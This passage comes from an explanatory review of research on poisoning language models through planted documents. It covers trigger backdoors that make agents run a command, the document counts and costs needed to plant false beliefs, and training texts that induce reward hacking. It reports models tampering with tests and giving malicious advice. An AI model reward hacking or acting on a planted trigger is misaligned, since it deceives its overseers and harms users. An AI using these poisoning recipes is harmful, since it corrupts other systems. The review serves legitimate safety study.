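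The researchers think a pretrained model can't show what it has learned about the trigger because it hasn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. If so, a developer may learn little from a low score right after pretraining. In one of the three runs with the natural trigger, the pretrained model scored 1.3%, yet all three finished agents scored above 87%.

Clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger, so the planted text caused the behavior. The planted text didn't hurt ordinary performance. After pretraining, the largest models trained on it averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The agents with the natural trigger responded about as often to file paths that weren't in any planted document as to paths that were, so they had learned a general pattern and hadn't just memorized a list.

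The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the team tested them on different requests. The rare string came with everyday tasks such as finding files or reading logs, and the team had removed requests to download or install anything. The natural trigger came with requests to set up a machine, where downloading and running a script is fairly normal, so some of its advantage may come from the requests. The controls the team describes also don't include the same setup requests with a different type of path, so it is unclear how much these agents were responding to the path and how much to the setup request.

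Average success rose substantially with model size for both triggers. The main runs used the same corpus for every model, which isolates the effect of size. But results varied greatly between runs, and the best run at 0.6 billion parameters beat the worst at 1.7 billion. The researchers expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they acknowledge that this is an extrapolation, since their largest model is a tiny fraction of the size of those models.

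They also credit both Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues with showing that behaviors planted in pretraining survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This is correct for Zhang and colleagues, but Souly and colleagues ran only a small test of simulated safety training, after which they wrote that their pretraining attacks "do not persist". The mistake is a little surprising because Rando and Carlini are authors of both papers. It also makes two successful tests of persistence look like three. Those two aren't fully independent, because Zhang, Rando and Carlini worked on both.

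### Stating a rule and showing it

The agent experiment compared two kinds of planted documents. Demonstrations, as the researchers call them, were sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary prose that presented the connection between trigger and command as fact.

Prose declarations worked far better than conversations. In the largest agent with the natural trigger, Pass@32 was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for conversations, and Pass@1 was 50.9% and 0.1%, respectively. With the rare string, Pass@32 was 10.5% for prose and 0.0% for conversations. This might be surprising, since the conversations look much more like the situation in which the agent is later supposed to act.

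The researchers suggest that training on conversations teaches a model a pattern of response, which later conversations can easily overwrite, while training on prose teaches it something closer to a belief about what a situation requires. Clean post-training teaches the agent to use tools but doesn't contradict that belief. They took the idea from synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains models on many invented documents that treat a claim as true.

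This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The prose documents also came in a wider range of styles than the conversations did, which might have helped. Conversations aren't always ineffective, since Zhang and colleagues used them for all four of their behaviors and three survived. Still, the comparison shows that a planted document doesn't have to resemble a chatbot transcript to affect what a finished agent does. This may be the study's most important result on whether ordinary published writing can influence a model's behavior. Filtering is also harder, because a page of plain prose contains no chat format for a filter to detect.

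### How many documents the agent backdoor took

The study gives most of its doses as shares of the training data, but its appendix makes it possible to convert them to document counts. In the 100-billion-token corpus, 0.0005% was 2,500 documents and 0.01% was 50,000. The main experiments, at 0.1%, therefore used about 500,000 planted documents, or 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish.

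These documents were short. The 2,500 documents that made up a 0.0005% share totaled 500,000 tokens, or about 200 each, while those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680. The 2,500 documents therefore contained only about a fifth more text than the 250 in the gibberish experiment, and the main dose contained about 240 times as much text as those 250.

The smaller doses had little effect. The team tested each setting once, using the more effective prose design. The percentages below are Pass@32 after all post-training. Larger models were trained on larger corpora.

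| Planted documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Natural | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | not reported |
| 2,500 | Natural | 0.0% | 0.0% | not reported |
| 2,500 | Rare string | 0.1% | not reported | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

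The 1.4% for the largest model is the basis for the paper's claim that the backdoor persists at a share of one in 200,000. That is about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and the Pass@1 of 0.07% is roughly 22 of 32,000 attempts. The effect is probably real, because the same agent never produced the command on these tasks without the trigger, but it is too weak to be of much use to an attacker. The 1.4% is also higher than the 0.8% from twenty times as many documents, which the researchers attribute to chance differences between single runs.

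With 250 documents, none of the five runs produced the command after post-training. This is consistent with the gibberish result, because these documents contained only about an eighth as much text as the 250 in that experiment, the behavior was more complicated, and the team tested it after post-training. But it does show that the headline figure of 250 documents doesn't hold for every kind of document and every behavior.

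Unlike the main runs, those in the table put equal numbers of documents into corpora of different sizes, so they could in principle show whether the required number stays constant as training data grows. But most of the results are at or near zero. Only the bottom row covers all three sizes at a dose that clearly worked for at least one of them, and its success rates from left to right are 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Success should have fallen steadily as the share shrank if only the share mattered, or stayed about level if only the number of documents did. Neither happened, and with one run per setting, chance could account for much of the pattern.

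Another comparison suggests that these results are noisy. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 20.8% in a single run with 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens. In the main runs, a model of the same size was trained on ten times as many documents in 100 billion tokens, and none of its three runs scored above 9.4%. The extra clean text may have weakened the backdoor, or the single run may have scored high by chance.

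### Clean preference training against a fine-tuning backdoor

A study from June 2026 had a very different outcome. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning and followed it through preference training. The backdoor was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

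Their fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of a model refusing a harmful request. Changing 90 of these examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90% immediately after fine-tuning. The team then gave the models clean preference training with either DPO or PPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that, in this setting, trains the model to score well with a separate reward model, which has learned from people's preferences. Either method brought the success rate close to zero for every model. Even with 180 changed examples, the smallest Qwen model had no successes after clean DPO.

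The results changed when the team also tampered with the preference data, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever the trigger appeared. In the smallest model, changing 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs produced a 100% success rate after DPO. Changing 1.5% of the preference pairs and none of the refusals produced 92.8%. With PPO, tampering with the preference data had almost no effect by itself, but it preserved the fine-tuning backdoor in the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates such a backdoor without eliminating it.

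Their experiments give only partial support for this. In the two-stage tests, tampered preference training replaced clean preference training, and the backdoor was still working when it began. These tests therefore show that bad preference data can stop a backdoor from being removed, but not that a removed one can come back. The team's three-stage experiment on Llama tested the idea most directly, because it put clean DPO between the fine-tuning backdoor and tampered PPO. The clean DPO largely removed the backdoor, and the tampered PPO did not revive it, though something might remain in the model that a different method could revive.

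### What later training pushes against

One way to reconcile these findings is to ask whether the clean training opposed the planted behavior. DPO illustrates why this could matter. For a prompt with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, it adjusts the model to increase

log σ( β [ log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began, β is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows when the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. DPO therefore acts directly only on the answers in its dataset, and affects other behavior only as far as the lesson generalizes.

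Sanderson and colleagues used preference pairs about harmful requests, and their backdoor was compliance with harmful requests. The clean pairs didn't contain the trigger, but what the model learned from them evidently also applied to prompts that did. Zhang and colleagues included safety data in their post-training, and compliance with harmful requests was also the only behavior that didn't survive in their experiment. The safety data had no obvious bearing on producing random characters or repeating prompts. In the agent experiment, DPO again used pairs about safety, which had nothing to do with a command that appears next to a certain type of file path, and it barely changed the success rate.

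If this is right, post-training defends well against planted behaviors that developers already train against, but poorly against those they haven't thought of. The idea comes from comparing studies that also differed in their models, doses and training stages, though, and no experiment has varied this factor alone. Some evidence doesn't fit it well. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. And in the 2026 experiment with planted public comments, supervised fine-tuning removed more than half of a preference for one named entity over another, although it wasn't aimed at that preference.

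*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined how ordinary further fine-tuning affects a broad range of backdoors introduced into LLM agents through fine-tuning. The further training erased some backdoors, weakened others and left others in place, which also suggests that no simple rule will cover every case.

Zhang and colleagues propose testing commercial models more directly. A developer could plant harmless backdoors in a full-scale pretraining run, at several doses, and check which still work when the model is ready for release. This would test the backdoors at a model size, amount of data and length of post-training that outside researchers can't afford to reproduce.

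## Experiments that taught models beliefs and dispositions through documents

Most of the planted documents described so far connected a trigger to a response, and little else in the training data contradicted them. Someone who wants to spread an idea needs a model to accept it even when other pages contradict it. Much of the evidence on this comes from AI safety researchers who want to overwrite a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, set traps for misbehaving models, and build test models whose false beliefs they know in advance. They mainly use synthetic document fine-tuning.

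### Writing documents for a false world

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out a procedure that later studies have largely followed:

1. The researchers write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, with background and explanations.
2. They reduce this description to a set of key facts.
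3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it online, such as news articles or textbooks, and develops each type into more specific ideas.
4. The language model writes several documents for each idea, then criticizes and revises each one.
5. The researchers train an existing model on the whole collection as if it were more pretraining text.

In one of their examples, the team wanted a model to treat 450°F (232°C) as the standard oven temperature for cakes, although recipes normally call for 350°F (177°C). In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on 40,000 documents, training it only to predict the next token of articles and similar texts. They then checked whether the claim appeared in its answers to users.

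Wang and colleagues also define belief by how a model behaves. The twelve false claims they tried fell into three groups. Some were false accounts of news events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Others concerned events before the cutoff, and the rest were egregiously false, including the one about cakes. In their hardest test, they described both the true world and the false one to the model and asked which was more likely.

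The fine-tuned models accepted most of the claims, but on the hardest test, belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. Results could also differ between tests of the same claim. After training on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity, Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but correctly rejected it when shown descriptions of both that law and the inverse-square law. A model's answer to a single question is therefore poor evidence of what it has learned.

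### How deep the beliefs went

Six months later, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested in *Believe It or Not* how closely such beliefs resemble what a model learns in pretraining. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They added the web pages because models trained only on the invented documents tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

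For comparison, the team also planted the same claims in two other ways. The first was a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the conversation begins. The team had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and used the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, a technique that directly alters the parameters linking a subject to a fact about it.

The first group of tests measured generality, or whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't ask about it. For the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues asked the model for code to run a smart oven, a web page with a baking recipe, and temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the example they chose for their summary, they asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Only memorizing a sentence about cakes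 would not be enough to change that estimate.

Models trained on the documents applied most of the planted claims in all these kinds of task, but did worse on egregious claims. They also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean after training only on English documents. A good system prompt worked about as well in the generality tests. AlphaEdit mostly failed, probably because it changes one association at a time and the team was planting detailed stories.

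The second group of tests measured robustness, and the system prompt did much worse on these. The team told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that supported the planted claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Models given the claim in a system prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents usually kept it and often argued back with supporting details from the invented world.

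Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. Letting it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens hardly changed its answers, and it switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one transcript about cakes, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still chose 450°F. They suspect that current reasoning training gives models little incentive to question what they have already learned.

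The third group looked inside the models with probes. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. For a list of activations *h*, the probe calculates

P(true) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose *w* and *b* by fitting the probe to statements whose truth they know. The team fitted a probe to general-knowledge questions and applied it to the planted claims. For most of them, it classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. Egregious claims were again the exception.

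Claims from a system prompt also passed this test, so the team devised a stricter one. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they hadn't planted. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. This procedure had a good chance of finding any single direction in the activations that separated planted falsehoods from truths. The probe separated most of the false claims from the true ones, but not the most plausible false claims.

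| Class of claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly held | Detected none |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Detected 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
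| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. The invented documents expressed surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. The team planted true facts in the same way to control for such quirks but acknowledges that some could remain.

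The behavioral scores can also mislead, because the team discarded ambiguous responses. A Claude model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the reported rate is *F*/(*F* + *T*), where *F* and *T* are the numbers of responses on each side. A model that hedged in half of its answers and gave the false claim in the other half would score 100%. The results for events after the cutoff are less impressive than they look, because the team chose surprising true events and the original model often assigned the false version a higher probability before any training.

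The model generally learned claims better when they were already plausible to it. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility from one to ten predicted much less. The number of documents an advocate or propagandist needs probably depends heavily on how well the claim agrees with what the model has already learned.

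### How many documents a belief took

For many claims, 40,000 documents were more than enough. In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues compare models trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000. At 10,000, models often gave false answers to direct questions about the subtle claims and about events before the cutoff. More documents than that still helped with egregious claims and with the harder test in which the model sees both versions of the world.

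These documents averaged about 500 tokens, so 2,000 to 10,000 of them contain about 1 million to 5 million tokens. The gibberish experiment used 250 documents, so this range is 8 to 40 times as many documents but only about 2.4 to 12 times as much text. The range is wide because the team tested only four doses, and the figure for any particular claim could fall almost anywhere in it.

The team paid about $80 to have Claude 3.5 Haiku write the 40,000 documents on each claim, and estimated that GPT-4.1 Nano, a cheaper OpenAI model, would have cost about $16. An individual could easily afford this, so the cost of writing the documents is unlikely to stop a determined person.

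Repetition could partly replace new documents. The team reduced the number of different documents but kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model trained on each document more often. This didn't weaken the model's belief in plausible claims, but it did weaken its belief in egregious ones. Belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions when the team used 2,000 documents about 20 times each instead of 40,000 different ones. A web publisher can't count on such repetition, because deduplication removes repeated copies.

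The team tested six claims in models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that belief stayed level or rose with size. They think larger models generalize better from small amounts of fine-tuning data, which resembles what Souly and colleagues wrote about backdoors. But the team measured how strongly the models believed the claims, not how the minimum number of documents changes with size.

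Later studies have used similar or larger numbers of documents. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They compared these with a single model trained on documents about thousands of claims, with only 200 to 500 documents per claim. A tag stating the claim preceded each of this model's documents. After training, they put a new claim in the tag and checked whether the model would treat it as its own knowledge.

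On simple questions, the original model acted on the new claim as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model had seen no documents about the claims in the test. It had learned a general habit of accepting whatever the tag contained, so the result is not evidence that 200 documents are enough to plant a belief. When the researchers challenged its answers, it also gave up the claims more often than the models that had trained on 10,000 documents about one claim.

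Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used an even larger collection in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They used 164,470 documents, or about 90 million tokens, to teach a 27-billion-parameter model to add a certain symbol to an answer whenever it recognized that it was taking a test. An earlier project had used a collection of similar size, so this figure looks more like a convention than the minimum needed.

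### What made documents effective

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their documents to find out which features mattered. They began with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the universe context, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. They then had Claude revise them with a different feature in mind each time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context helped substantially, as did restating the claim more clearly and directly. Making them look more realistic helped much less.

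A correction to the earlier study supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had reported that revising the documents greatly increased belief. In June 2025 they disclosed that, because of a bug, the language model hadn't received the universe context when it wrote the first drafts, so some drafts were inconsistent. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly, which suggests that its main benefit had been to repair those inconsistencies.

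Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts that generated them. At one extreme, they trained a model only on paraphrases of the universe context. It did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on a varied collection, but much worse when it had to apply the claim to something else. A writer who rephrases one article thousands of times might therefore get a chatbot to repeat a claim without using it in its reasoning. Plain explanatory text also worked less well than documents in recognizable genres, even when the amount of text was the same.

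The results were about the same whether the team attributed the same claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable fictional ones, or to nobody. This was surprising because earlier research had suggested that models learn to give more weight to sources that look reliable. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. These results apply only once a document is in the training data. A respected source may still help a page get through a developer's quality filters, which the experiment didn't involve.

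Disclaimers also had less effect than one might expect. The team put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and false, and in another version listed the specific errors. Belief in egregious claims fell, but belief in more plausible ones barely changed, even though the models could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked. These documents gave a short warning followed by a long text that treated the claim as true, whereas a real fact-check argues against the claim throughout, so the result doesn't show that fact-checking articles spread the claims they debunk.

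The team did find one reliable way to stop a model from absorbing a claim. They trained it on conversations in which a system prompt described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they tested the model without that instruction, it didn't treat the claim as true. They suggest the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

Conversations without such an instruction planted beliefs as effectively as documents did if the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's messages. In the agent backdoor experiment, however, prose that stated a rule worked far better than sample conversations. The results may differ because those agents went through clean post-training before the test, while Slocum and colleagues tested their models without any.

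### Concentrated text and scattered text

In these studies, 2,000 to 10,000 documents could make a model believe something, but the conditions differed greatly from those facing someone who publishes on the web.

The largest difference between these experiments and pretraining is how concentrated the documents are. Invented documents made up half of the collection that Slocum and colleagues trained on, and they typically used batches of eight, so an average batch had about four documents on the same claim. In a pretraining run with 786,000 tokens per step, a single 500-token document would make up about 0.06% of the text in its step, and most steps might contain none. A writer would have to add about 520 million such documents to a 260-billion-token corpus to make up half of the text. If only the number of documents matters, and not their share of the text, a few thousand might be enough.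 Published experiments give little evidence of where between these extremes the number needed to teach a belief would fall when the documents are scattered through pretraining.

Timing also favors the fine-tuning experiments. The model sees the invented documents after all its other training and is tested immediately. Knowledge from a web page has to last through the rest of pretraining and then through post-training. If the claim is contested, the model also keeps training on pages that contradict it, and how this competition affects the number of documents needed is a separate theoretical question. However, if Souly and colleagues are right that the number of gradient steps matters, the fine-tuning experiments lose some of the documents' effect by packing four into each batch. On balance, a contested claim still looks harder to teach in pretraining.

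Slocum and colleagues also used a different training method, LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. LoRA adds the product *BA* to a large table of numbers *W* in the model, where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables. The size of this addition mattered less than the amount of training. The smallest possible addition did much worse after one pass through the 40,000 documents, but was highly effective at instilling beliefs after ten.

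Concentrated training also leaves traces that broader training doesn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 20 of which had been taught false facts. They ran each model and its original on the same random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. An automated investigator that had this information and could ask each model five questions identified the general topic for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator that could ask fifty questions but lacked the information.

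The team thinks these traces are a form of overfitting. When every document has the same topic, a model can reduce its loss by always favoring that topic. Training on fewer documents left fainter traces but also weaker belief. Adding ordinary web pages also made the traces fainter, and even one page for every ten documents had a large effect. The added pages noticeably weakened belief in the planted facts in the smallest Llama model, but weakened it less in two other models.

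This is the closest these studies come to testing what happens when other text dilutes a planted claim, but it mixes in at most two web pages per planted document. In a 260-billion-token corpus, 5 million planted tokens would be mixed with about 52,000 times as much other text.

Planted beliefs may also seem deeper than they are, partly because the training makes the model less strict in general about what it treats as true. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on 10,000 documents about one false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept its unrelated beliefs, but didn't always adjust related ones to fit the false claim.

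No published study appears to have put a fixed number of documents about a false claim into pretraining corpora of different sizes, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who planted a bias toward false answers, but their text was too repetitive to show how few documents would have been enough.

### Documents about how AI models behave

Documents can also change a model's dispositions. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. A model hacks rewards when it gets a high score by violating the intent of its task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code. The researchers wrote two sets of documents about Claude, one set in a fictional world where it often hacks rewards and the other in one where it never does. The documents discussed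 reward hacking without demonstrating it.

The team further trained pretrained models on one set or the other for three passes. The set in which Claude hacks rewards had 149.9 million tokens, and the other had 92.3 million. They then gave each model tasks that tempted it to cut corners. They also gave it a scratchpad for its reasoning and told it that the scratchpad was hidden from oversight. The table gives the results for their two most capable models before any post-training.

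| Model and measure | Before the documents | After "Claude hacks rewards" | After "Claude never hacks rewards" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL: reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku: reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The documents moved behavior in the expected direction, although the changes were modest and a few other models didn't follow the pattern. Documents in which Claude never hacks rewards (last column) made hacking rarer, but they also made the models reason about reward more often, a side effect that advocates' documents could also have. The team thinks this happened because some of the documents presented following the user's wishes as the best way to maximize reward.

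Post-training removed most of the effect. Right after training that rewarded only correct formatting, a Haiku model trained on the first set tried to tamper with coding tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set. More realistic post-training reduced the rate to zero or nearly zero and left only slight increases in ordinary reward hacking, some of which could be chance. Supervised training on example answers removed more of the effect than reinforcement learning did. The team applied the two methods separately and expects commercial developers, who would use both in sequence, to remove still more.

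The pro-hacking documents may still have had some effect after supervised training. In a further experiment, the team took models that showed almost no reward-seeking after that training and trained them in an artificial setting that encouraged reward hacking. The models that had earlier trained on the pro-hacking documents then sought reward substantially more than the others. Hu and colleagues call all of this work preliminary and name the volume of text as a key limitation. Most of the change occurred within the first 59 million tokens, which is still about 140 times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

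In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted politically, but the shift weakened as questions moved further from the training material. It still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on many descriptions of harmful AI might come to act like them. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned behavior, in which an AI system acts against human intentions, made the models notably more misaligned. Extra documents about aligned behavior lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effects shrank in post-training but did not disappear.

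This is better evidence about ordinary published writing than any of the fine-tuning results, because the models trained on the documents during pretraining and still differed after post-training. But it doesn't show how many documents a writer would need to publish. All the models had the same number of parameters, so the study can't show whether that number would stay constant in larger ones. The researchers also deliberately increased the amount of chosen text, and they recommend that developers do the same when they want a better-behaved model. Someone who only publishes pages can't decide how much a developer will use them.

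## Fine-tuning experiments and theory on why the count can matter more than the share

The pretraining experiments suggest that the number of planted documents can predict a backdoor better than their share of the corpus does, but they don't show why. An explanation has to cover how much a model learns from each planted document and how much of that it loses while training on everything else. If it loses little, extra clean text makes little difference, so the count matters more than the share. Most of the evidence on this comes from fine-tuning, where runs need less compute and are easier to repeat.

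### What a model learns from each example

Researchers knew before 2025 that a few examples could have a large effect in fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters to follow instructions. In one experiment, they used about 5,000 examples of judging whether a text was positive or toxic, and planted examples that taught the model to treat any text containing a certain name as positive. With 100 mislabeled planted examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the name from tasks it hadn't trained on.

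With 100 correctly labeled examples, the rate was still 55.6%, and with 400 it rose to 77.6%. The team had picked these examples for their likely effect, so they weren't typical, but the result suggests that someone could shift a model's judgment without planting anything false.

The number of tasks containing planted examples also mattered. In another experiment, the team tried to ruin the model's answers on any task when the name appeared. When they put 756 planted examples into only two training tasks, scores on other tasks dropped by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop for a clean model. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, scores dropped by 43 to 46 points.

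Model size had opposite effects in these two experiments. After the same 100 examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as the smallest model. But in the attack on all tasks, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost only 25.0.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five passes over a set of 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were harmful. In one version the harmful examples complied with dangerous requests, in another they expressed hostile views of Joe Biden, and in a third they taught a backdoor that made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year. The team scored each behavior from 0 to 1 and subtracted the model's score before training.

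Bowen and colleagues then estimated how this gain changed with the logarithm of the number of parameters, after allowing for the dose and the model family. The coefficient was 0.063 for dangerous requests and 0.040 for political bias. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on dangerous requests and 0.09 more on political bias. For the backdoor, the coefficient was 0.024, and the result could have been chance (*p* = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger versions learned less, though the researchers suggest that the smallest version may have been unusually easy to influence.

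Every run in the study used 5,000 examples in total, so the results can't separate the effect of count from the effect of share. The lowest share of planted examples, 0.5%, was also about 3,000 times the share that 250 documents made up in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus. The study adds evidence that larger models often learn more from the same planted examples.

This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models after fine-tuning on thirteen datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much its behavior deteriorated. But the researchers ran each combination only once, so they may have missed a modest trend.

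The smallest count so far is ten planted examples, from a demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that these were enough to make an open model reliably write code with a serious vulnerability. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise. The article, which drew on a report in The Register, doesn't give the number of clean examples, the sizes of the models or the number of tests, so readers can't calculate the share of planted examples or the success rate.

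Ten fine-tuning examples also aren't comparable with 250 web pages, because the person who fine-tunes a model chooses the learning rate and how many times the model goes over each example.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

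Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions answered with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and these had a stronger effect than the code did. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

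To find out why, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found one, which they call a "toxic persona", that was more active in all the misaligned models. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made that model misaligned too, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations improved their behavior. The bad examples therefore seem to have strengthened a character that GPT-4o had already learned in pretraining, which would take much less data than teaching it a new one.

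Fine-tuning on only about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. When the team fine-tuned models on natural text written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Most of the striking results come from artificial data that repeats the same kind of error thousands of times.

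Betley and colleagues later produced a broad change with far fewer examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names from an American book published in 1838, and the model began to answer general questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported a much weaker effect in open models in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026).

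Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, looked for the smallest set of bad advice that would make a model misaligned. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on all 5,900 of their examples of wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295), which takes about 18 gradient steps in batches of 16, had at least as strong an effect. A single pass through 1% of the examples (59) had little effect.

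The team repeated 59 examples until the model had taken as many steps as in the full run. The 59 most influential examples produced most of the full effect, while the 59 least influential produced almost none. This fits the hypothesis by Souly and colleagues that successive gradient steps matter, but it also shows that some planted documents have more effect than others. Even at 5% of the data, one selection led to misaligned answers about 60% of the time and another only 20%.

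The team estimated an example's influence by comparing the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. Outsiders would find this hard to do for a commercial model. The most influential examples also differed between model families, and a separate classifier's harmfulness ratings only partly predicted influence. A writer therefore can't easily tell from a text how strongly it will affect a particular model.

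### When clean data strengthens planted data

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data strengthened a backdoor. If planted documents compete with clean ones, adding clean data should weaken the backdoor or leave it unchanged. They planted examples that all contained a trigger, usually a common first name in the user's request, and then added clean examples of the same kind of task without the trigger or the planted behavior.

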